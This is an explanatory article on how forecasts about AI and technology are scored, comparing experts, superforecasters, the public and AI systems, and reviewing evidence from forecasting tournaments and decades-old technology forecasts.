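# How well experts, superforecasters and the public forecast AI, and whether a good track record carries over

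## How forecasts and forecasters are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence predict, usually with a number, what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and when. Governments, companies and researchers collect them from specialists in AI and its effects, forecasters with a proven record on world events, and members of the public. Most of the methods for checking these forecasts against what happened come from meteorology, where forecasts of rain have to be checked every day.

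Suppose that in the summer of 2025 an AI researcher expects the best AI system to score 75% by the end of 2030 on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) in hard mathematics. A superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, expects 50%. An official who has to plan around one of the two numbers wants to know whom to believe. Real disagreements can look much like this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results of LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. On FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days, the median expert expected a top score of 75% by 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%.

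### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Studies select domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, without first checking their past forecasts. Most surveys before LEAP contacted researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. LEAP invites a broader group of highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and 339 of them completed at least one of the first three surveys. People who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, made up 14% of those invited to LEAP but 28% of respondents, while employees of top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and found that the headline results barely changed.

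Superforecasters are selected for the accuracy of their past forecasts. LEAP has 60 of them. Most finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, launched in 2011. A team in that tournament, the Good Judgment Project, first identified superforecasters. The rest of LEAP's superforecasters built up a strong record on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes the group's record as one in "prior geopolitical forecasting tournaments". The IARPA tournament's questions ran from a few weeks to several months, so the selection was strict but covered a different subject and a much shorter span than a question about AI in 2030.

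LEAP's public sample is about 1,400 Americans, whose answers the researchers weight by age, gender, ethnicity, income, education and party to match the US population. The participants came largely from the most engaged people in the institute's earlier studies, some of which lasted several weeks. Weighting can't correct for their higher engagement, and a typical American would probably give the question less thought.

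### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequencies: of the things the forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Discrimination is a different ability, that of giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that do not. (Meteorologists call calibration "reliability" and discrimination "resolution". Forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when its outcome becomes known, and the word has only that meaning here.)

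Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau gave an early example of poor calibration in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). In the 85 rain forecasts he examined, it rained only half the time when forecasters had given a chance of 80% or more. Rain became more frequent as the stated chance rose, so the forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones to some extent, but the chances they gave were too high.

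The score that now carries his name combines both abilities in one figure. For N yes-or-no questions, with p the probability given to "yes" and y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33. Brier added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large as modern ones.

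In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits exactly into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. In group k the forecaster said P_k on n_k occasions, and the event followed on a share f_k of them. Let f be the share of events over all N questions. Then:

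- calibration error = Σ (n_k/N) × (f_k − P_k)²
- discrimination = Σ (n_k/N) × (f_k − f)²
- uncertainty = f × (1 − f)
- Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on the events. Suppose three forecasters each predict the same ten events, of which seven happen, so that uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three. Forecaster A says 70% every time. Forecaster B says 100% for five events, all of which happen, and 40% for the other five, of which two happen. Forecaster C sorts the events into the same two groups as B but understates the difference between them, saying 80% for the first group and 60% for the second.

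| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the ten events to prepare for. C is badly calibrated but still beats A, and C's fault is easier to correct. Anyone who had noticed the pattern could read C's 80% as 100% and C's 60% as 40%, which would give them B's forecasts. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert give the general rule that statistical correction can repair calibration but can't create discrimination. In practice, the correction requires a long record, because an apparent pattern in ten questions may be chance.

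### Honest reporting and the log score

The Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. If the gap were not squared, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best, on average, by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a score "proper" if honest reporting gives the best expected score. Brier expected that forecasters who stated certainties beyond their skill would soon find they were "fooling nobody but" themselves. Witkowski et al. (2021) explain in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters who receive their proper score as payment maximise their expected pay by reporting honestly. But Murphy and colleagues warn that if only the top few win a large prize,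 a forecaster may gain by exaggerating and hoping for luck.

The log score is also proper. It is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened), and again lower is better; a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident errors. If an event fails to happen after a forecast of 99%, the Brier penalty is 0.980 and the log penalty is 4.6. After a forecast of 99.9%, the Brier penalty is only slightly higher, at 0.998, but the log penalty is 6.9. At 100%, the log penalty is infinite. If one of B's five certainties had failed, B's Brier score would have been 0.22, still better than A's, which would have been 0.25, but B's log score would have been infinite. Which rule is more suitable depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. For questions about catastrophe, where a forecaster may give 0.1% or 0.001%, the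 choice of rule can determine which forecaster scores better.

### Forecasts of a number

For questions whose answer is a number or a date, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue, LEAP usually asks for three quantiles, which are the values that the forecaster thinks the answer has a 25%, 50% (the median) and 75% chance of falling below. LEAP scores each quantile with a lopsided penalty, often called pinball loss, which is also proper. For the quantile at level t, the penalty is t times the shortfall if the forecast was too low and (1 − t) times the excess if it was too high. Guessing too high on the 25% quantile is penalized three times as heavily as guessing too low by the same amount, and the ratio is reversed for the 75% quantile.

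The driverless-car question shows how the scoring works. The typical expert's three quantiles for 2030 were 8%, 20% and 35% of trips, and the typical superforecaster's were 4%, 8% and 20%. If the true share is 10%, the three penalties add up to 11.75 for the experts and 5 for the superforecasters. If it is 25%, they add up to 9.25 for the experts and 17.5 for the superforecasters. The totals are equal at a share of just under 17%, so the experts will score better if the 2030 share is above that, and the superforecasters will score better if it is below.

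When forecasters give a whole probability curve instead of three points, the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For every possible x, the curve gives a probability that the value will be at or below x. The CRPS in effect adds up the Brier scores of these probabilities.

A simpler check is coverage, the share of stated ranges that contain the true value. An 80% interval runs from a forecaster's 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, so over many questions it should contain the true value about 80% of the time. If it does so only 50% of the time, the forecaster was overconfident. Coverage is calibration applied to ranges, and it has the same weakness. A forecaster could reach 80% by making eight of every ten ranges so wide that they always contain the true value and the other two so narrow that they never do. Coverage also needs many questions. With ten independent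 ones, a forecaster whose 80% intervals are perfectly calibrated will still capture six or fewer of the true values about 12% of the time.

### Hard questions and simple baselines

Raw scores on different questions are hard to compare. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can expect a Brier score of about 0.05 on events that have a 95% chance of happening and 0.24 on events with a 60% chance, so someone who answers only easy questions will tend to score better than an equally skilled forecaster who answers hard ones. Forecasting late also improves scores. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied tournament data in which average accuracy rose steadily over the twelve weeks before a question resolved, because news kept arriving and fewer outcomes remained possible. A forecaster who joins in the last week therefore has an advantage unrelated to skill.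 They distinguish performance, which is the score itself, from skill, which is the lasting trait behind it. They compare performance to the score of a one-on-one basketball game, which would be different if the same two players met again.

The common remedy is to standardise scores. For each question, the scorer subtracts the average score of everyone who answered from the forecaster's score, then divides by the standard deviation of those scores. The result measures how far above or below average the forecaster was, in units that are the same for every question. LEAP makes this kind of adjustment before awarding prizes. More elaborate models also give extra weight to the questions that best separate strong forecasters from weak ones.

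Standardised scores compare forecasters only with one another, a weakness that matters a great deal for AI. If everyone underestimates progress, the person who underestimates it least gets an excellent score but may still be badly wrong. Evaluators therefore also need a simple baseline, a mechanical forecast that takes no judgement. Brier used the long-run frequency of rain. In his worked example, it rained on three days out of ten. A forecast of 30% every day would have scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better, and the real forecasts scored 0.19.

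A weak baseline can make a forecaster look better than they are. Siegert argues that the long-run average is often too easy to beat, and that if a series has a trend, or each value resembles the last, the baseline should take that into account. His example is a set of computer forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, a period of warming. The forecasts had an average CRPS of 0.138 degrees, which is 37% better than a baseline that used the average of all the summers (0.22), but 23% better than one that used the previous summer's temperature (0.18). Benchmark scores and AI revenues have mostly climbed much faster than summer temperatures, so a baseline that assumes the trend will continue is much harder for their forecasters to beat than one that assumes no change.

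### Late scores and few outcomes

None of these formulas can produce a score until the outcome is known. The researcher and the superforecaster who disagreed in 2025 about the end of 2030 may wait more than five years for a score, and the official has to plan well before then. Murphy and colleagues suggest judging people on short-run questions and then giving more weight to the long-run views of those who did well. Whether this is sound depends partly on how likely a good short record is to arise by luck. LEAP settles questions for which no hard data will exist by asking its own panel when the date arrives. One such question is what share of panelists will describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. A good score on that question would show that a forecaster had predicted expert opinion, which can be wrong even about the present.

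The other difficulty is that all forecasts on the same question are scored against a single outcome. For example, 339 experts and 60 superforecasters forecast the driverless-car share for 2030, and there will be only one result. If it is 10%, the superforecasters' win should count as one success rather than 60 independent ones, because they read much the same news and reasoned in much the same way.

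When Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, reviewed its record on AI, it had 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 people but only 64 yes-or-no questions to score them on. The crowd's Brier score was 0.207. Metaculus ran a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right and let chance decide the 64 outcomes, and the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation probably understates the role of luck because it treated the questions as independent. A single new training method can raise scores on a dozen AI benchmarks in the same year, so a forecaster who happened to expect it would get a dozen questions right for the same reason.

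### Surveys and tournaments

How people are asked also affects what a score means. A survey typically asks its questions once, pays respondents a fixed sum or nothing, and doesn't let them revise their answers later. The best-known surveys of AI researchers worked this way, with payments that did not depend on accuracy. Respondents who want to sound a warning, or to calm people down, lose no money by slanting their answers. The wording of a question can also shift the answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of whatever number a respondent sees first) among the weaknesses of expert surveys.

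In a tournament, participants forecast many questions over a set period, under scoring rules known in advance, and the most accurate win. They can revise their forecasts as news arrives. Metaculus weights each forecast by how long it stood, so one held for two weeks counts twice as much as one held for one week. Updating quickly and correctly therefore improves the score, which means tournaments partly measure forecasters' willingness to keep following the news.

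LEAP combines features of both. Like a survey, it sends panelists questions roughly once a month and pays a fee for each round, but it also awards prizes under proper scoring rules. Panelists can edit their answers only for a short time after each survey appears. To see how views change, the Forecasting Research Institute repeats some questions in later surveys. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the first repeat, in which panelists in the eighth survey again answered a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 from the first survey, held in the summer of 2025.

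These differences make some comparisons hard to interpret. If experts answer an unpaid survey in ten minutes and superforecasters spend months in a tournament, a gap in accuracy may come from the conditions rather than the people. LEAP removes much of this problem by giving everyone the same questions, but the groups still spend different amounts of time on them. In its first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29.

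## Whether accuracy on world events is a lasting skill

A forecaster can finish near the top of a tournament through skill, luck or both. Luck doesn't carry over to the next set of questions, so researchers check whether the people who did best in one period also do well in the next. Most of the evidence comes from the IARPA tournament that produced the first superforecasters and a second one the agency launched in 2017.

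### The Good Judgment Project

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers launched the Good Judgment Project in 2011 to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction and whether people can improve at it. The project was one of five academic teams in IARPA's forecasting tournament. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) report in *Superforecasting* that the tournament ran until 2015 and drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions.

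The questions resembled those that US intelligence agencies put to their own analysts. Moore, Swift and colleagues list them with their opening and closing dates in *Confidence Calibration in a Multi-Year Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. On 8 November 2011, for example, forecasters began to predict whether Greece would still be in the EU the following June, whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January, and whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before the new year. The Berlusconi question closed four days later, when he resigned. A question about a South African visa for the Dalai Lama was open for only two days. Of the questions that opened before December 2012, the longest, on whether Iran would blockade the Strait of Hormuz, ran for 17 months, and most of the others closed within six.

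The score for each question was the average Brier score over the days it was open, and the project won by a wide margin every year. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute these wins to five things: finding talented forecasters, training them in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, putting the best in elite teams, and combining the forecasts with new algorithms. Mellers et al. (2014) assigned forecasters to conditions at random because people who choose to take a course or join a team may already be better forecasters.

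After each year, the project put its new superforecasters, the top 2% of forecasters, together in elite teams. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that these teams significantly outperformed every other group and that their members were more likely to share news and question one another.

### Regression to the mean

The top 2% of forecasters in a single year will include some who were merely lucky. The group's luck should be average the next year, so its score should fall towards everyone else's. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and the fall is larger when chance accounts for more of the score.

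*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports that superforecasters maintained high accuracy two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. Luck alone could not have produced that result. But the project had also given them able and highly motivated teammates, whose help may have hidden some regression toward the mean. Mellers et al. accept that both the superforecasters' own skill and their new teams played a part, and call superforecasters "partly discovered and partly created". Some of the advantage may therefore disappear when a superforecaster answers a questionnaire alone.

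The second IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, gives a cleaner estimate of how well scores persisted because it covers all forecasters instead of a promoted few. IARPA randomly assigned forecasters among three research groups. Himmelstein and colleagues, who belonged to one of the groups, analysed its two seasons. They ordered the questions by when they resolved, split them in half and compared each person's accuracy across the two halves.

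| | Season 1 (2018) | Season 2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 volunteers | 547 paid online workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Average time a question was open | 68 days | 87 days |
| Average number of questions per forecaster | 14 | 55 |
| Correlation between first-half and second-half accuracy | 0.36 to 0.40 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

The ranges reflect three different ways of scoring accuracy. Forecasters in the second season each answered about four times as many questions, which probably helps explain the higher correlations, because luck averages out over more questions.

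These correlations allow a rough estimate of how far top forecasters fall back toward the average. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% in the first half are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the typical forecaster. With a correlation of 0.36, the same people would be about 0.9 standard deviations better in the second half, and roughly one in ten would finish in the top 2% again. With a correlation of 0.66, they would be 1.6 standard deviations better, and a little over a quarter would finish in the top 2% again. A single season is therefore enough to find a group of good forecasters, but it is much less reliable for identifying exceptional individuals.

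### Tests, behaviour and past results

A track record takes time to build, so researchers have looked for quicker ways to spot good forecasters. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants in the Good Judgment Project made about 199 events over two years. The more accurate forecasters had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. They also spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often. Training and working in a team helped too.

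Himmelstein and colleagues compared the value of such traits with that of past results. Before the first season, volunteers spent an average of 51 minutes on tests. Four tests measured reasoning, using number series, visual patterns, probability problems and word problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Two questionnaires measured thinking style, such as willingness to argue against one's own beliefs. Volunteers also answered 50 true-or-false questions about current affairs and said how confident they were in each answer.

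The tests predicted accuracy only weakly. In the first season, the correlation between the combined reasoning score and accuracy was about 0.2. Tests and demographic details together explained 14% of the lasting differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second, after allowing for which questions people had answered and when. Education was the best predictor among the volunteers but did not predict accuracy among the paid workers, perhaps because only 11% of them had a bachelor's degree.

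Past results became the stronger predictor once 20 questions had resolved, and their predictive value kept growing. With results from 80 questions in the first season, the full model explained 57% of the lasting differences in accuracy on the remaining questions. In the second season, it explained 35% after 80 questions and 53% after 200. These figures use the most elaborate of the three measures of past skill. With a simple average of standardised scores, the final figures for the two seasons were 34% and 41%.

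The 57% and 53% are somewhat inflated because the researchers fitted the model to the same later questions they used to evaluate it. In a stricter check, they used the model to predict accuracy on questions it had not been fitted to. Predictions from the tests alone had a correlation of 0.22 with actual accuracy in the first season and 0.21 in the second, while predictions from past performance had correlations of 0.41 and 0.55. Past performance was the better guide, but much of people's later accuracy remained unpredictable.

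In the first season, until 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past accuracy did. Much of this came from people who went back and revised their answers. The pattern did not recur in the second season, when the paid workers had to make at least five forecasts per session and so differed less in how active they were.

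For the second season, the researchers cut the test battery from 106 items to 36 without seriously reducing its predictive value. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster, later drew attention to a study that found people's own accounts of their expertise or thinking habits were of little use. The most impressive predictors in that study compared each person's forecasts with the consensus. This method needs no resolved questions, but it could underrate someone who is right when the consensus is wrong.

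Calibration on the current-affairs quiz was a less useful sign of forecasting skill. Himmelstein and colleagues cite the study by Moore and colleagues for the findings that people tend to be overconfident in their forecasts and that skilled forecasters tend to be well calibrated. On the quiz, average confidence exceeded the share of correct answers by 2 percentage points among the volunteers and by 15 points among the paid workers. But the correlation between overconfidence on the quiz and forecasting accuracy was only about −0.14 in both seasons, so the quiz could not replace a record of real forecasts.

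Giving better forecasters more weight also improved the combined forecast. In the first season, it lowered the crowd's average Brier score from 0.271 with equal weights to 0.236 (on the scale that runs to 2). In the second season, the score fell less, from 0.339 to about 0.324. Weights based on the tests alone gave a score of 0.239 in the first season, nearly as good as the best result. An organisation that wants only a better group forecast may not need to know exactly who its best forecasters are.

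### The claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%

The best-known claim comparing superforecasters with experts is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. If true, this would suggest that general forecasting skill can outweigh both specialist knowledge and secret evidence.

The figure appeared in November 2013 in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius, who attributed it to a participant in the project. Later writers often cited a different source, a study by the IARPA programme manager Seth Goldstein and his colleagues. The study compared the Good Judgment Project's best method with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. In that market, analysts traded on the outcomes of events, and the prices served as probabilities.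 The project's Brier score of 0.15 was 34.7% lower than the market's 0.23.

The column can't have relied on the finished study. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. They suggest that Ignatius may have seen results from the previous year, but say they don't know.

The study also did not test superforecasters separately. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a 2022 review by technicalities (a username), Yagudin and the research consultancy Arb, originally said that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community. A reader objected that the winning method had combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants and a few dozen superforecasters. A representative of Good Judgment confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool,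 and Arb corrected the review. In a 2017 article, even some of the project's own researchers had described the result as a victory for superforecasters.

The two sides also combined their forecasts in different ways. The project's algorithm took each person's most recent forecast and gave more weight to people with better records, more expertise and stronger test results. It then "extremized" the combined probability, pushing it towards 0 or 1. If several people with partly different evidence all say 70%, they have more evidence together than any one of them has alone, so the combined probability should often be higher than 70%. A common way to extremize is to raise the odds to a power. For example, a power of 2 turns odds of 7 to 3 (70%) into 49 to 9 (84%).

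The analysts had no such help, and their market seems to have had little trading, which makes prices less accurate. When the project used its own prediction market, its forecasters did about as well as the analysts did in theirs, and the plain average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Arb therefore concluded that part of the 34.7% advantage came from the algorithm and not from the people. The study doesn't show how much, because nobody applied the algorithm to the analysts' forecasts.

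Another problem is that Goldstein and his colleagues chose the winning method after seeing the results of about twenty. The best of twenty methods will usually look a little better than it really is. They replied that several others were within 2% of the winner, so choosing it afterwards probably explains only a small part of the gap.

It is also unclear how far the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. A reader commenting on the review noted that analysts tend to specialise, while the questions covered the whole world. A specialist on the Horn of Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble. Analysts chose which questions to answer, but some may have used the market to try questions outside their field.

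Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer indirect evidence for the superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year, the project ran a prediction market only for superforecasters, and the company's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between its accuracy and that of the project's algorithm. The algorithm had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% a year earlier, so a superforecaster market might also have beaten the analysts' market. This inference is plausible, but it combines results from different years and questions, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the superforecaster market and the algorithm were equally accurate.

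Arb found few other studies that compared good forecasters with experts. In the one it considered best, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Only an unpublished extension of that research compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. Arb was 99% confident that good forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but found no comparable support for the claim that they beat experts.

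### Superforecasters, the public and AI systems on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares superforecasters with the public on the same short-run questions, which come from data series such as share prices and from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In the human round of 2024, *ForecastBench* (2025) gives a Brier score of 0.096 for the median superforecaster forecast and 0.121 for the median public forecast over 498 questions, a gap too large to be chance. The institute has not yet repeated the human round, but AI systems have improved since. By October 2025, the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several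 AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This compares new AI forecasts with human forecasts from 2024 on different questions, and the institute warns that its adjustment for the different questions becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, and that AI systems may just copy the market prices they receive with some of the questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by August 2026 neither the leading AI system nor the superforecaster median had reliably beaten the prices. The old human baseline seriously weakens the ForecastBench comparison, but a newer contest also points to a narrow gap between humans and AI. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional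 forecasters at Metaculus outscored a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily be chance.

### Technology and longer horizons

The tournaments show that accuracy persists when the new questions resemble the old ones. The topics ranged from elections to bond yields, so the skill is broader than knowledge of one country or market. But few of the questions concerned technology, and those were mostly about what governments would do with it rather than what a new technology would be able to do. For example, forecasters had to predict whether North Korea would test a nuclear weapon or whether Egypt would start building a nuclear power plant.

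Many of the geopolitical questions also favoured people who expected little to change. For example, Greece stayed in the EU, Assad stayed in office and Iran did not blockade the Strait of Hormuz. The same expectation could lead to errors on questions about AI benchmarks, where scores have often risen quickly. Superforecasters may well adjust for this, but we can't tell from their tournament records whether they do.

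Himmelstein and colleagues call it an open question whether their results would apply in other fields, especially those where forecasters have more expertise. They suspect that past performance would be even more informative there, but they did not test this. Arb was less sure that general skill would be enough. It gave a 40% chance that expertise brings significant benefits in complex fields such as machine learning, because people need to understand how AI systems improve with scale before they can predict new abilities. It also noted results from Foretell, a forecasting tournament run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A team that included Yagudin, who co-wrote the review, had a relative Brier score four times better than the team officially made up of "top forecasters".

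The tournaments' short horizons leave an even larger gap in the evidence. The average question in the second IARPA tournament was open for less than three months, and even the 17-month question about the Strait of Hormuz was short compared with a forecast about AI in 2040. Frequent updating was one of the best early signs of accuracy among the volunteers, but it can't help someone who gives a single forecast for 2040. That person has to rely on judgement about slow trends and possible breakthroughs, and none of these tournaments ran long enough to test that judgement.

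## How technology forecasts made decades ahead turned out

No forecasting tournament has run for 20 or 30 years, so researchers study accuracy over such long periods by checking old forecasts whose dates have passed. The share they judge correct ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from different rules for what counts as correct.

### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

In 1967, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each one on a five-point scale. The second-highest rating, "Okay", meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of "Okay" or better, which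 counted as accurate.

The judges gave their highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave their lowest to forecasts of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and missile defence. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Albright suggests that computers were already getting steadily more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to extend those trends.

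The economist Kay (1998) draws a slightly different lesson in *The future is not what it used to be*. He argues that someone in 1966 who projected past rates of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated change only in electronics. The two accounts are compatible, because Kahn and Wiener could be right that businesses would use computers everywhere without knowing how powerful the computers would be. A list of things that will or won't exist tests whether forecasters can predict that a technology will come into use, but not how powerful it will be, which matters more for a question about a benchmark score.

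Kahn and Wiener gave no probability for each item, but wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies chances between 17% and 83%, so everything on the main list should have been above 83%. If Muehlhauser is right, Kahn and Wiener were much more overconfident than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. However, Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

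### Forecasts that named a year

A stricter test is whether an event happened at about the predicted time. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1980 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1994 and 2006.

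Forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38% to 39% of the time, and those 11 or more years ahead only 14% of the time. The long-range forecasts did worse even though the rule allowed a wider margin of error, which was four and a half years either side at a 15-year horizon but less than one year at a three-year horizon. The study excluded forecasts more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so the 14% figure does not directly measure accuracy at horizons as long as Kahn and Wiener's.

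Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of the forecasts, and only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a related report that Fye's co-author Carie Mullins wrote for the US Defense Department in 2012. In that report, methods that extended quantitative trends predicted timing better than methods that relied on opinion. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters dated events too late as often as too early, so moving every date in the same direction would not have helped. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, though the data didn't show why.

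Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, then funded a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), which set out to check at least 400 forecasts. Mullins treated each one as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to some strange verdicts. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space ground stations would have in 1985. Mullins marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but she marked the forecast wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985, too early for the 30% rule. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

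### Military technology in 2020

The most favourable result comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), written by two senior officials at the US Army Research Laboratory. They extracted 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. Ten army scientists judged whether each technology existed yet, and could give partial credit. A technology counted as existing if anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or used one in the field, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

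Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems scored 0.87 on average, and forecasts about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. The difference is too large to be due to chance. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

Kott and Perconti's rule was generous in several ways. If someone predicted in 1995 that a technology would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, they would count the prediction as correct. Fye and colleagues' rule would make it wrong, because the technology came 15 years early and the margin was seven and a half. Kott and Perconti also turned cautious statements, such as that a technology might be available if research went well, into flat predictions that it would be. They left out statements too vague to judge, and they had no way to count important technologies that nobody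 had predicted. Their list includes contradictory predictions, with one source saying that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons and two others expecting an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft. Because the average combines statements from different sources, it can't serve as any one forecaster's track record.

Kott and Perconti compare their result with a small study by Parente and Anderson-Parente. In 1981, forecasters predicted that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and the other nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

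| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Counted as correct if | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 | 33 | Eight judges on average rated it "Okay" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology events with a stated year | 1 to 10 | It happened within 30% of the horizon around that year | 38% to 39% |
| Fye and colleagues | The same | 11 or more | The same | 14% |
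| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care | 30 | The predicted outcome, yes or no, was right in 2011 | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | 20 to 29 | A working system existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Only Fye and colleagues compared different horizons under a single rule, and they found that longer forecasts did worse. The longest horizons in the table have some of the highest hit rates, but hit rates also depend on the kind of claim. "It will exist by 2020" is easier to get right than "it will first appear in about 2020", and most arguments about AI timelines concern the second kind.

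### Why these studies may settle little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed this evidence for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from old forecasting exercises.

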